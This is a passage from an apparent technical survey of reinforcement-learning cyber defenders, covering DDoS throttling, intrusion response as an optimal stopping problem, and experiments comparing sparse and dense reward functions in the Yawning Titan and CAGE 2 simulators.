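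Finer control needs more decisions and more memory. Heseding's 2022 poster, *Reinforcement Learning-Controlled Mitigation of Volumetric DDoS Attacks*, used reinforcement learning to choose how broad each filter should be. Fast network switches hold a limited number of filter rules, and blocking each sender precisely takes a separate rule. One rule for a whole block of addresses saves space but also catches innocent users in that block. In a flood from hundreds of thousands of machines, a defender may have to use broad rules even if it can tell the senders apart.

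### Measuring legitimate traffic during a real attack

Calculating the reward in router throttling requires knowing how much of the traffic was legitimate. In a simulator, the designer knows this because they created the users and the attackers. In operation, nobody knows exactly. As Malialis points out, if the target could reliably identify the attack traffic, it could filter it out and would not need to learn drop rates.

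One way around the problem is to finish training in the simulator. The trained agents act on traffic load alone, so they no longer need the labels. But then nothing corrects the policy if real users and attackers behave differently from the simulated ones. Training is also slow, taking 100,000 simulated episodes for 30 agents, and each server needs its own training run.

The alternative is to keep learning on the real network, which requires an estimate of the legitimate traffic. Estimating the total is easier than labelling every packet. An online shop that normally completes 1,000 purchases an hour and now completes 300 can tell that many customers aren't getting through, even if it can't tell which packets were theirs. The thesis suggests comparing traffic with the habits of regular customers, or checking which addresses had visited before the attack. It cites research on the CodeRed worm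 that found only 0.6% to 14% of the addresses had appeared before.

Estimates like these can be biased. In the earlier example, suppose 4 of the 6 legitimate units come from returning customers and 2 from first-time visitors. Suppose also that the target counts only familiar addresses as legitimate. A defender that delivers the 4 and drops the 2 gets a perfect reward of 1, even though it has dropped a third of the legitimate traffic. More training would make it better at blocking first-time visitors. An attacker could also have its machines visit the site before the attack so that the target counts their traffic as legitimate.

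Malialis tested the agents with random errors of up to 2 megabits per second in the routers' measurements, and the best version still beat AIMD by 17 points. But random errors tend to cancel out over many steps, unlike the errors of a rule that always miscounts new visitors. Difference rewards need even more information. In the three-router case, router C needs the exact amount of its own traffic that was legitimate, 1 unit of 6, to calculate what would have happened if it had dropped nothing.

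Agents that learn on a live network also experiment on customers' traffic. The 102 agents needed about 200 steps to match AIMD and 2,000 to reach their best performance. Malialis estimates that the first would take less than a minute and the second three to seven minutes, assuming each step takes 100 to 200 milliseconds. That is fast enough to be useful in a long attack, but in the first few hundred steps the agents choose many of their drop rates partly to see what happens. In a test with 30 agents, starting from a policy trained in the simulator removed most of this early loss.

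### Harm to legitimate traffic in recent work

*Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (2026), a paper on protecting connected medical devices, reports that Zhou and colleagues used PPO to train a flood defender for a network of small connected devices. The defender achieved a "mitigation effectiveness" of 96.3% and forwarded 94.1% of legitimate traffic, compared with 90% for Malialis's defender. The networks and attacks were different, so the higher figure doesn't show that the newer defender is better.

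It also matters whether the defender had to drop the lost 5.9%. If mitigation effectiveness means the share of hostile traffic removed, a defender with these rates in the small example would forward about 5.6 legitimate and 0.4 hostile units to a server with room for 10. It would be dropping legitimate traffic while 40% of the server's capacity was unused. The reward function in router throttling discourages this, because it rewards the agents for letting legitimate traffic through whenever there is room.

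Some newer work measures the quality of service users receive as well as the volume of traffic. *QoSentry* is a learned flood defender for software-defined networks, in which a central program controls the switches. It uses a variant of the deep Q-network and, according to ANR GRIFIN's *Article published in the Journal of Network and Systems Management* (2025), aims to preserve access and performance for legitimate users. The researchers tested it with emulated user behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Scalable and QoS-Preserving DDoS Mitigation* (2026), a thesis presented in May, pursues the same goal through three related methods and notes that fixed defensive rules can add delay.

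Delay should be measured separately from the share of connections that succeed, because a defence can let nearly all legitimate connections through and still slow them down. *EdgePoW* (2026), which doesn't use learning, makes each client solve a small puzzle before it can connect, and the puzzles get harder during a flood. At the start of a simulated attack, 98.6% of legitimate connections still succeeded, but the typical connection needed three retries and took 3.1 seconds, compared with 23 milliseconds in quiet conditions. The harder puzzle takes about 0.3 milliseconds on a desktop computer and about two thirds of a second on a cheap connected device, according to the paper's formula.

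Other current defences don't try to separate users from attackers. In *HYDRA* (2026), a study of floods against satellite networks, one defence limits every sender whose traffic crosses a congested link. This avoids the measurement problem, but innocent senders on that link may lose capacity too. If the cap is fixed, those who send less than it lose nothing. If the defence instead lowers everyone's limit step by step, more innocent senders are likely to lose capacity as the congestion continues.

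Even a defence that does little harm to legitimate users has to decide when an attack has started. *EdgePoW* reports a test in which, at one detection threshold, waiting three seconds instead of one before responding cut the false positive rate from 1.6% to 0.3% but let through 1.12 million connection requests before the defence took effect, up from 385,000.

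## Learning when to block: intrusion response as a stopping problem

A flood is easy to notice because it overloads the server, but an intruder may produce only a few extra alerts. If the defender acts too early, it interrupts service for nothing. Waiting brings more evidence but also gives any intruder more time.

Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler, at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, treat intrusion response as an optimal stopping problem. Optimal stopping is the mathematics of choosing the best moment to act, such as when to sell an asset whose price keeps changing. In their first models, the designer fixes the defensive actions and their order, and the defender learns only when to take each one. Their evidence comes from simulators and emulated networks.

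### The model

*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) describes an organisation whose clients reach its servers through a gateway that is also open to attackers. Time passes in steps of 30 seconds. At each step t the network has a hidden state sₜ, which is 0 if there is no intrusion and 1 if there is one. An intrusion has a 1% chance of starting at each step, so it starts after 50 minutes on average, and it continues until the defender ends it.

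The defender never observes the state. It sees how many severe alerts, milder warnings and login attempts occurred in the latest step, and from these counts it calculates a belief, b(1), which is the probability that an intrusion is under way. It then either continues or uses one of a limited number of stops, L. Each stop triggers the next action on a fixed list:

1. Revoke user certificates and recover the accounts that the attacker has taken over.
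2. Drop traffic from addresses that the intrusion detection system has flagged.
3. Block all incoming traffic at the gateway, which ends the intrusion but also the service.

The reward depends on the hidden state and on lₜ, the number of stops left:

reward for continuing = R_sla + sₜ R_int / L

reward for stopping = sₜ R_st / 4lₜ

Here R_sla is 1 point for maintaining service, R_int is −10 points for being under intrusion, and R_st is 50 points for stopping one. After the last stop the episode ends and all rewards are zero. If the defender has only one stop, continuing earns 1 point in normal operation and −9 during an intrusion, while stopping earns 12.5 points during an intrusion and nothing otherwise. (One line of the proof uses 50 instead of 12.5, but the conclusion is the same with either.)

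This reward function has no separate penalty for acting, so a stop loses the defender only the service points it would otherwise have earned. Blocking the gateway loses a lot, about 100 points, because the next intrusion is 100 steps away on average. Using one of the milder stops by mistake loses a single point, plus the chance to use that stop later. At the next step the defender again earns the full point for service, even if it is still dropping traffic from flagged addresses that belong to legitimate users. The model represents a complete block fairly well but a lasting partial block poorly. The reward in router throttling represents partial blocks better, because it falls with every legitimate packet lost.

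### The threshold theorem

Hammar and Stadler prove that the best policy in this model consists of L thresholds, one for each number of stops left:

stop ⟺ b(1) ≥ α*ₗ, where α*₁ ≥ α*₂ ≥ … ≥ α*_L

With l stops left, the defender should act when its belief reaches α*ₗ and wait otherwise. The threshold is lowest when all the stops remain and highest for the last one. The defender therefore needs less suspicion to revoke certificates than to block the gateway.

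When the defender can stop only once, the beliefs at which stopping is best form a single interval. Stopping is best when the defender is certain of an intrusion, because each step of waiting loses 9 points and gives it no new information. The interval therefore extends up to 1, and its lower end is the threshold.

If the defender can stop only once, this holds however the alerts are distributed. With several stops, the alert counts must be totally positive of order 2, which here means that a higher count is always stronger evidence of an intrusion. Hammar and Stadler judged this condition reasonable from the counts they measured. An attacker who silenced the alarm system would violate it, because an unusually low count would then suggest an intrusion.

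The model also assumes that, given the hidden state, the alerts in one step are independent of those in the next. On a real network, a backup job can set off alerts for ten minutes, and the defender would count each step's alerts as new evidence of an attack.

A threshold policy has the practical advantage that anyone can read it. With three stops it is just three numbers, and a manager who learns that the defender will cut off all customers at a belief of 60% can object before anyone installs it. A policy trained with PPO, by contrast, is a neural network, which in these tests had two layers of 32 units each. But the thresholds are only as meaningful as the belief, which depends on how well the designer has estimated the alert probabilities.

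### From alerts to a decision

The defender updates its belief after each step with this formula:

bₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) = C × Z(oₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁, aₜ) × Σ P(sₜ → sₜ₊₁) bₜ(sₜ)

The sum runs over the possible earlier states. P is the probability of moving from one state to another, Z is the probability of observing alerts oₜ₊₁ in the new state after the defender takes action aₜ, and C scales the results so that the beliefs add up to 1.

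Suppose that a burst of alerts occurs in 10% of normal steps and in 50% of steps during an intrusion. The defender starts with a belief of 1%. An intrusion may have begun since the last step, which raises the belief to 1.99%. Then a burst arrives:

b(1) = (0.0199 × 0.5) ÷ (0.0199 × 0.5 + 0.9801 × 0.1) = 0.092

One burst therefore raises the belief only to about 9%, because of the same base-rate effect as in the earlier blocking example. Further bursts raise it quickly. If the defender can stop only once, by blocking the gateway, solving the model numerically with these alert probabilities and the rewards above gives a best threshold of about 61%. Raising the value of service, R_sla, from 1 to 2 raises the threshold to about 84%.

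| Bursts in a row | Belief | Service worth 1 point (threshold 61%) | Service worth 2 points (threshold 84%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | Wait | Wait |
| 2 | 36% | Wait | Wait |
| 3 | 74% | Block | Wait |
| 4 | 94% | Already blocked | Block |

With service worth 1 point, a mistaken block costs about 112 points, of which 100 are for lost service and 12.5 are for the intrusion that the defender can no longer catch. Each step of delay during an intrusion costs 9. If the defender's only choice were between blocking now and blocking 30 seconds later regardless of any new alerts, it should block now whenever it puts the probability of an intrusion above 11%. The best threshold is much higher because the defender can use those 30 seconds to check more alerts and may then decide not to block. The basic blocking rule leaves out this value of waiting because it considers only a single decision.

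When service is worth 2 points, a mistaken block loses about 212 points, and the defender should wait for a fourth burst. If the designer had left R_sla at 1 when the true value was 2, the defender would cut off every customer after the third burst, even though there was a 26% chance that nothing was wrong. The theorem guarantees that a best threshold exists, but where it lies depends on the point values the designer chooses.

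### Learning the thresholds and testing them

Calculating the best thresholds exactly is impractical for a realistic range of alert counts, so Hammar and Stadler use a reinforcement learning algorithm they call T-SPSA. It starts with random thresholds. In each round it shifts every threshold a little up or down at random, runs one simulated episode with the shifted thresholds and another with the opposite shifts, and compares the total rewards. The estimated slope for threshold i is

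[J(θ + cΔ) − J(θ − cΔ)] ÷ 2cΔᵢ

where θ is the list of numbers that set the thresholds, Δ is a list of random +1s and −1s, c is the size of the shift and J is the total reward of an episode. The algorithm then moves the thresholds in the direction that earned more. It can settle on thresholds that are only better than their neighbours, so the researchers run it several times from different starting points.

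To obtain realistic alert counts, they built an emulated network of 31 components, with web servers, databases, scripted clients and the Snort intrusion detection system. They recorded 21,000 steps, a little over a week of running time, and the simulator drew its alert counts from these recordings. They then trained a separate policy against each of three scripted attackers.

| Attacker | Method | Stops needed |
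|---|---|---|
| Novice | Noisy port scans, password guessing and some software exploits | 1: revoke certificates |
| Experienced | Quieter ping scans, password guessing and more exploits | 2: also drop flagged addresses |
| Expert | Quieter ping scans and exploits only, no password guessing | 3: also block the gateway |

The novice clearly raised the alert counts. The counts for the other two attackers mostly overlapped with those of normal operation.

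Each training run lasted 10,000 episodes and took about four hours. The learned policies prevented the intrusion with a probability close to 1 and rarely stopped before it began, though early stops were more common against the two quieter attackers. The policies earned clearly more reward than a rule that stopped at any alert, and more than a policy that followed Snort's recommendations. Their reward was close to that of an ideal defender that knew exactly when the intrusion started. T-SPSA learned faster than PPO, although both came close to the best possible reward within an hour. T-SPSA also beat a classical detection method that applies the same threshold, 0.75, to every stop.

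Results on the emulated network were only slightly worse than in the simulator. This is encouraging about the software, since its commands actually revoked certificates and changed firewall rules. It is weaker evidence that the defender would perform similarly on other networks, because the simulator's alert counts came from the same emulated network. Each evaluation on the emulated network also used only five episodes, compared with 500 in the simulator, so an occasional needless shutdown would be hard to measure.

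Using a separate policy for each attacker also makes the problem easier. The policy for the novice has only one stop, which revokes certificates, so it can't block the gateway by mistake. A real defender doesn't know in advance how many actions an attack will require. Against the expert, even perfect timing ends with every client cut off, because no gentler action in the model works.

### Attackers who adapt

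An attacker can evade a fixed threshold by staying just below it. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) therefore let the attacker choose when to begin an intrusion and when to abandon it. As a worst case, they assume the attacker sees all the defender's alerts and past actions.

The defender now has seven stops. Between dropping flagged addresses and blocking the gateway, it can drop traffic that triggers alerts, one priority level at a time. Each stop used raises the chance that the intrusion ends at a given step. The rewards are

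stopping with no intrusion = R_cost / l

stopping during an intrusion = R_st / l

continuing during an intrusion = R_int

with R_cost = −2, R_st = 20 and R_int = −1. Continuing with no intrusion earns nothing. The attacker's reward is always the defender's with the sign reversed.

This time the reward explicitly penalizes stopping, but the penalty is small. Blocking the gateway by mistake loses the defender 2 points, the same as one minute of intrusion, compared with about six minutes in the single-stop example above. There is also no penalty for cutting off clients during a real intrusion. Looking only one step ahead, a defender with one stop left should use it whenever it believes the probability of an intrusion is above about 9%. Doubling R_cost would raise that threshold to 16%.

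The defender's best reply to any attacker strategy again uses thresholds on its belief, provided that higher alert counts are stronger evidence of an intrusion. The attacker also uses thresholds, but on the probability that the defender will stop. It begins an intrusion when that probability is low and abandons one when it is high. To find strategies for both sides, the researchers used fictitious self-play, in which each side repeatedly learns the best reply to the mix of strategies the other has used so far. The process approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. The learned strategies are partly random, so the attacker can't be sure exactly when the defender will act.

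The attacker did best when the defender believed there was about a 25% chance of an intrusion. At that level, the defender is uncertain what is happening, but its estimate is too low for it to have used up its stops.

On the emulated network, intrusions lasted two steps on average against the learned defender and three against Snort, a difference of 30 seconds. The learned defender blocked the most attack traffic, but also slightly more client traffic than Snort. Whether stopping intrusions 30 seconds sooner is worth blocking more client traffic depends on the organisation. Training with a higher R_cost might have led to a different balance.

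Intrusion length is a poor measure by itself. The rule that stops at any alert had an average intrusion length close to zero because it had usually made all seven stops, including the complete block, before an intrusion began. It also blocked more client traffic than any other defender.

As the simulated attacker learned, both Snort and the any-alert rule earned less reward, while the learned defender improved. For safety reasons, Hammar and Stadler did not test the strategies on the real network that the emulation represents. They argue that the close match between simulator and emulation gives confidence that the strategies would work on the real network.

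### Larger networks

A defender with only a single belief about the whole network can't tell which machine to act on, but tracking every machine separately soon becomes unmanageable. *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) studies a network of 64 nodes (servers, switches and gateways), each of which can be in one of six zones, discovered or not, and compromised or not. That gives 24 possible states per node and 24⁶⁴, or about 10⁸⁸, for the whole network.

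They break the problem up by dividing the network into ten workflows, such as a web service or a mail service, and each workflow into its nodes. For each node, they treat which action to take and when to take it as separate problems. The defender can now move the node to another zone, redirect or block its traffic, shut it down or revoke access to it. Computers can solve all these small problems in parallel.

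The defender's objective adds up, over all nodes and discounted over time,

η × (workflow utility) − (intrusion cost)

where the utility grows with the number of nodes still working in a service. The intrusion cost includes a charge for the defensive action itself. The weight η sets the exchange rate between service and security, and the researchers chose 0.4. They don't explain how an organisation should choose it, although η has the same influence here as R_sla in the earlier example.

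Each node can be undiscovered, discovered or compromised, so the belief consists of three probabilities and the threshold becomes a curve. The researchers approximate it with a straight line. The defender acts when

b(discovered) + θ₁ b(compromised) > θ₂

Training sets the parameters θ₁ ≥ 1 and θ₂ > 0. The rule for each node therefore gives the probability that the node is compromised at least as much weight as the probability that it has been discovered, and the rule is still easy to inspect.

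The learned strategies approached an equilibrium both in the simulator and on an emulated copy of the network, while a general-purpose self-play algorithm made little progress in the same time. A rule that shut down a node whenever there was an alert received less and less reward as the attacker adapted.

The decomposition assumes that each node apart from the shared gateway belongs to only one workflow, and that breaking into one node doesn't make it easier to break into another. But real intruders often use one machine to reach the next, and one login server may support every service in an organisation. The model also assumes that any defensive action removes the intruder from the node, although blocking a node's traffic, like isolating a machine, leaves the intruder in place.

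### The thesis, and what happens on a busy day

The doctoral thesis *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) combines these three studies with three more. One concerns services that run as several copies, where the defender decides when to recover a copy and how many to keep. Another covers long-running, stealthy attacks and a defender that learns while it operates. The last applies causal modelling and a search through possible future actions to CAGE 2. The thesis also presents the software used in the experiments as an open-source platform, so other researchers can build emulated networks and check the results.

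Hammar describes the outcome as the first demonstration of optimal security response on an IT infrastructure. The infrastructure was emulated, and "optimal" refers to the mathematical model with its stated rewards and alert probabilities. Those probabilities can easily change. In one of the thesis's measurements, Hammar varied the number of harmless clients using the test network, and the number of alerts rose and fell with it.

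Suppose that in the worked example a busy afternoon raises the chance of a burst in normal operation from 10% to 20%, and the defender keeps using the old figure. After three bursts in a row it calculates a belief of 74% and blocks the gateway. With the correct figure the belief would be only 29%, well below the threshold. The defender would be most likely to make this mistake when the most customers were online, and the reward function gives one point for a step of service however many clients are connected.

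## Whether to put a price on each action: the sparse-reward experiments

In the stopping models, the best thresholds moved whenever the designer changed the value of service or the penalty for a mistaken stop. Most simulators need many more such numbers, one for each kind of action and each kind of damage. Using only simulators, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute have tested whether a learned defender does better without most of these numbers.

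The sparse-reward experiments compared dense rewards, which score many states and actions at every step, with sparse rewards, which score only a few outcomes. Many dense rewards include action costs, which are penalties for taking an action regardless of its result.

### What the usual reward functions charge

Yawning Titan is an abstract simulator in which a network consists of connected nodes with no operating systems or software. Andrew, Spillard and colleagues (2022), in *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation*, introduced it and charged for restoring and isolating nodes so that the defender wouldn't simply disconnect everything. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, list these values from the simulator's published code:

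| Action or state | Points |
|---|---|
| Isolate a node | −10 |
| Add a deceptive node | −8 |
| Restore a node | −1 |
| Make a node safe | −0.5 |
| Reduce a node's vulnerability | −0.5 |
| Scan the network, or reconnect a node | 0 |
| Do nothing | +0.5 |
| Each compromised node, once more than 30% are compromised | −1 |

They found no clear justification for the numbers, and some are hard to defend. The penalty for adding a fake node is eight times the penalty for wiping a real one, although only the wipe interrupts anyone's work. The full function has further rules, but this list includes no penalty for letting an intruder hold 15 of 50 nodes, and a defender that ignores the intruder earns half a point per step.

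CAGE 2 has a shorter formula, which its organisers give in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*:

R = −0.1(H − 1) − S − B − 10I

H is the number of ordinary machines on which the attacker has administrator rights, and S is the number of servers. The formula subtracts 1 from H because the attacker starts with one user machine that the defender can't clean. B is 1 if the defender restored a machine in that step, and I is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server.

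One restore therefore carries the same penalty as one enterprise server compromised for one step, or one user machine compromised for ten steps. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) explains that the penalty represents disruption to ordinary users. CAGE 4 applies the same one-point penalty, although Rice and colleagues found that the reward tables in its instructions leave it out.

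The formula also gives different kinds of damage the same penalty. It deducts 1 point per step for a compromised operational server, as it does for an enterprise server, although the attacker needs only one more action on the operational server to cause a disruption that carries a 10-point penalty.

### Five reward functions and one common score

The 2026 study trained defenders with five reward functions:

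| Reward function | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still among the user machines |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised node | Not tested |
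| Complex dense negative | −1 for each compromised node, −0.5 for a restore, −0.25 for a decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) built MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2, after finding bugs in the original, including one that made the defender's penalties inconsistent. They ran six pairs of scripted attackers and defenders in both versions and got closely matching rewards.

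In Yawning Titan, Bates and colleagues arranged between 2 and 50 nodes in a line. The attacker entered at a fixed node and attacked in 90% of steps, and its attacks always succeeded. The defender could scan the network or restore a node, and in most of the reported tests it could also place a decoy. For each combination of reward, network size and turn order, the researchers trained 25 defenders from scratch and ran each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The whole project took about 1,478 processor days.

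Comparing these defenders requires a score that doesn't depend on the reward used in training. The obvious choice is the number of compromised machines at the end of each step, but that misses some attacks. If the attacker takes a machine and the defender wipes it within the same step, the machine appears never to have been compromised. The researchers therefore used the larger of two counts:

score = max(machines compromised during the step, machines compromised at its end)

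A lower score is better. In Yawning Titan the best possible average is 0.9 if the attacker moves first, because in 90% of steps the attacker takes one node before the defender can react. If the defender moves first and has decoys, the best possible average is 0.

### Sparse rewards gave better average scores

These results are for defenders trained with PPO. The Yawning Titan figures are averages over all network sizes and turn orders, with decoys available.

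| Reward function | Yawning Titan, average | Yawning Titan, worst 5% | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | – | – |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, the best sparse rewards worked much better than the dense ones. With 50 nodes and the attacker moving first, all 25 defenders trained with each of the two best sparse rewards reached the optimum, and none of those trained with dense rewards did. The task was much harder when the turn order was random. The best sparse reward then left an average of 18 of the 50 nodes compromised, compared with 31 or 32 for the dense rewards. In MiniCAGE, the difference between the sparse positive reward and the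 standard reward is small, and their 95% confidence intervals (1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51) overlap slightly.

In Yawning Titan, the dense negative reward has no action costs and the complex reward does, yet their scores with PPO are almost the same. The advantage of the sparse rewards with PPO therefore can't come mainly from leaving out the costs. Action costs did seem to hurt defenders trained with DQN, which averaged 3.80 without them and 5.44 with them. The best sparse reward averaged 1.12.

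The dense negative reward did surprisingly badly, given that it penalizes nearly the same thing as the score measures. A defender that minimized the penalty perfectly would also score well, so the training must have failed to find that policy. The size of the penalty may be part of the reason. With 50 nodes it can reach 50 points per step, and the researchers found in a side experiment that large expected totals can disrupt PPO. The software they used limits the combined size of the updates to the policy and to the estimate of future rewards, so a large error in the estimate leaves little room to improve the policy. They fixed this for variants of the sparse positive reward, but report no dense-reward results with the fix.

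They did rule out the reward's positive sign as the explanation. Subtracting 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that it never rose above zero, made little difference in most tests. A dense reward of +1 for each clean node did about as well as a penalty for each compromised one.

### Why penalising only total failure works badly

Under the sparse negative reward in Yawning Titan, a defender that loses 49 of 50 nodes receives the same reward as one that loses none. When the attacker moved first, defenders trained this way received an average reward of 0.0, the maximum, while an average of 9.3 nodes were compromised. Once a defender stops losing the entire network, the reward gives it no further information about how to improve.

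In MiniCAGE, this sparse reward penalizes the defender only when the attacker disrupts the operational server, yet the attacker did so 4.93 times per episode, compared with 0.03 times under the standard reward. The penalty arrives only after the attacker has passed through several machines, so the defender has to learn which earlier actions would have stopped the attack.

The sparse positive reward avoids this because each episode starts with a clean network, so the defender earns points immediately and loses them as soon as something goes wrong. However, this reward needs clean steps to be reasonably common. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier version of the experiments, reports a setting where they were uncommon. The defender moved first and had no decoys, so a step could end clean only if the attacker did nothing, which happened 10% of the time. In a 50-node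 network, an average of 12.68 nodes were compromised under the sparse positive reward and 8.30 under the dense one. Adding decoys cut the sparse figure to 1.36.

### Whether the sparse defenders used costly actions sparingly

Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards can produce defenders that make sparing use of costly actions without any penalty for using them. If this were generally true, designers wouldn't need to estimate the cost of disruption at all. The score can't test it, because it counts only compromised machines, and wiping a machine while someone is using it makes no difference. The evidence is in the counts of what the defenders did. For MiniCAGE, per 100 steps, they were:

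| Event | Sparse positive | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Restores of user machines | 62.93 | 16.31 |
| Restores of enterprise machines | 3.01 | 57.36 |
| Restores of the operational server | 0.38 | 11.91 |
| All restores | 66.33 | 85.58 |
| Removals of malicious programs | 15.39 | 3.34 |
| Disruptions of the operational server by the attacker | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Restores fell by 22%, but removals more than quadrupled, so the total of the two fell by only 8%. The shift away from servers matters more, because wiping a server usually interrupts more people than wiping a laptop. Restores of enterprise machines and the operational server fell from about 69 to 3. Counting only restores, the sparse defender did less harm unless wiping a user machine is at least 1.4 times as disruptive as wiping a server.

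Even so, it wiped a machine in two steps out of three. Each of the five user machines was wiped about once every eight steps on average, which would make the machines nearly useless to their owners.

The researchers attribute the server restores to the penalties in the standard reward. Wiping a compromised enterprise server makes up for its penalty in one step, while wiping a user machine takes ten steps to do so, unless it also prevents something worse. Training therefore favours leaving the attacker on the user machines and repeatedly clearing it from the servers. But the attacker has to pass through the user machines to reach the servers, so the defender never removes the source of the problem.

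However, these penalties don't always lead to so many restores. The densely rewarded defenders in this study lost an average of 99 points per episode under the standard reward, while the CAGE 2 competition entries lost between about 11 and 57 against the same type of attacker. Each restore loses the defender a point and nothing earns points, so the entry that lost about 11 points averaged at most about 11 restores per episode. The baseline that Bates and colleagues used in 2023 lost 16 points on average, so it averaged at most 16 restores, far below the sparse defender's 66. Some of the best competition entries relied heavily on decoys, while another examined machines and removed the intruder before it gained full control.

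The comparison isn't exact. The original simulator had bugs, and the 2023 baseline trained for 75,000 episodes with settings from the competition's winning entry, while the 2026 defenders trained for the equivalent of 25,000 episodes with the software's default settings. Still, the comparison suggests that a well-trained defender penalized for restores can restore machines much less often than either defender in the table. The 2026 result may show mainly that sparse rewards work better when training is short and the settings aren't tuned.

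In Yawning Titan, how often the defender trained with the sparse positive reward restores nodes depends on who moves first. When the attacker moved first, this defender restored a node at all 100 steps, compared with 81 for the defender trained with the complex dense reward. About ten of its 100 restores did not follow an attack. When the defender moved first, it placed a decoy 99 times per episode and restored a node less than once. The sparse positive reward is the same for either method as long as the network stays clean.

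The constant restores may have been worthwhile against such a persistent attacker. When the attacker moved first, the sparse positive defender made about 19 more restores per episode than the complex dense one and avoided about 475 node-steps of compromise (a node-step is one node compromised for one step). The dense defender would be the better choice only if one restore did more harm than leaving a node compromised for about 25 steps.

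### What happens when attacks are rare

Most networks are under attack in fewer than 90% of steps. Suppose the attacker moves first but attacks only once in 100 steps on average. Over 100 steps, a defender that wipes the entry node at every step always ends with a clean network and earns 100 points under the sparse positive reward. A defender that wipes the node only after observing a compromise loses about one point and earns about 99. The sparse reward therefore gives a higher score for wiping the node 100 times than for wiping it once. A penalty of just over 0.01 points per wipe would reverse that ranking.

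Even a badly estimated penalty for each action can therefore prevent a lot of pointless disruption. The CAGE 2 competition provides some evidence for this. Its organisers also tested the entries against an attacker that did nothing, and almost all got the maximum score of zero, so they restored no machines. Bates and colleagues tested their sparse-reward defenders only against active attackers, so it isn't known how often these defenders would restore machines on a network that isn't under attack.

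### The worst episodes

Averages can hide rare disasters, so the researchers also measured conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst cases. For a reward X it is

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

where VaR_α(X) is the level that separates the worst share α from the rest. They set α at 5%, so with 1,000 episodes CVaR is the average of the worst 50. Since a high score is bad here, the worst cases are those with the highest scores.

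In Yawning Titan, the two best sparse rewards also did best in the worst 5% of cases. In MiniCAGE, they did worse than the standard reward. In the worst cases there, an average of 3.11 machines were compromised under the sparse positive reward, compared with 2.02 under the standard one. An organisation that could survive many small intrusions but not a single serious one might reasonably prefer the standard reward, particularly since the defender trained with the sparse reward let the attacker disrupt the critical server about nine times as often.

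Under CAGE 2's own reward, the sparse positive defenders lost an average of 1.37 points per step and the standard ones 0.99. But the sparse positive defenders had the smaller median loss, 0.97 points against 1.09, which suggests that a few very bad results raised their average. Bates and colleagues attribute this to disruptions of the operational server. At 10 points each, however, 0.28 disruptions per episode add only about 0.03 points per step, so they can't explain most of the difference. Long compromises of other servers may have contributed.

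The researchers suggest that more tuning might solve the problem. They also suggest that sacrificing enterprise machines to keep the attacker busy may be the best way to protect the operational server, though they consider that unacceptable on a real network. They leave training with CVaR as a constraint to future work.

### Hints for learning and real costs

Designers add terms to a reward function either as hints that help the agent learn faster or to represent real harm. Only the terms for harm should change which policy is best. Reward shaping usually means adding hints, and a badly chosen one can push the agent towards the wrong policy.

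Potential-based shaping avoids that risk. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward when the network moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The second term depends only on where the episode started, and the first shrinks towards zero in a long episode. The hints therefore don't change which policy is best. If Φ is minus the number of compromised machines and γ is close to 1, the defender loses about a point when the attacker compromises a machine and gets the point back when it cleans that machine.

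*CyGym* (2025) applies this method to the attacker's reward in a simulated defence against the Volt Typhoon hackers, but it still deducts 1 point from the defender's reward for a restore. Bates and colleagues note that it is unclear whether anyone can design a suitable potential for a defender that sees only part of the network.

Potential-based shaping could replace the hints in a dense reward, but not a penalty for disruption. If a defender wipes a clean machine, the network returns to almost the same state and the potential barely changes, but a user has still lost work. The sparse-reward experiments removed both the hints and the penalties for real disruption, although the case for removing the hints is much stronger.

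Reward values can also affect training in ways unrelated to what the designer wants. In the 2023 study, Bates and colleagues retrained the winning CAGE 2 defender 15 times with each of several modified rewards. Dividing every penalty by ten shouldn't change the best policy, but it raised the average loss from 17 points to 44 against an attacker that explored the whole network. Multiplying every penalty by ten made almost no difference. Raising the larger penalties tenfold while leaving the smallest unchanged increased the loss to 42. Against the more direct attacker, the average loss was close to 16 points with all these versions. A small bonus for uneventful steps had little effect against either attacker, and a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states made the results slightly worse.

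### Advice to designers, and two alternatives

In their April 2026 workshop paper, Hicks and colleagues recommend sparse rewards where the rewarded outcome is feasible to reach. They cite the experiments described here, and two of the researchers behind those experiments helped write the paper, so it isn't independent support. They also advise designers to justify and document the reward, and to start with small networks before moving to larger ones. They recommend judging a trained defender by which machines attackers reach and where the defender acts, as well as by the total reward.

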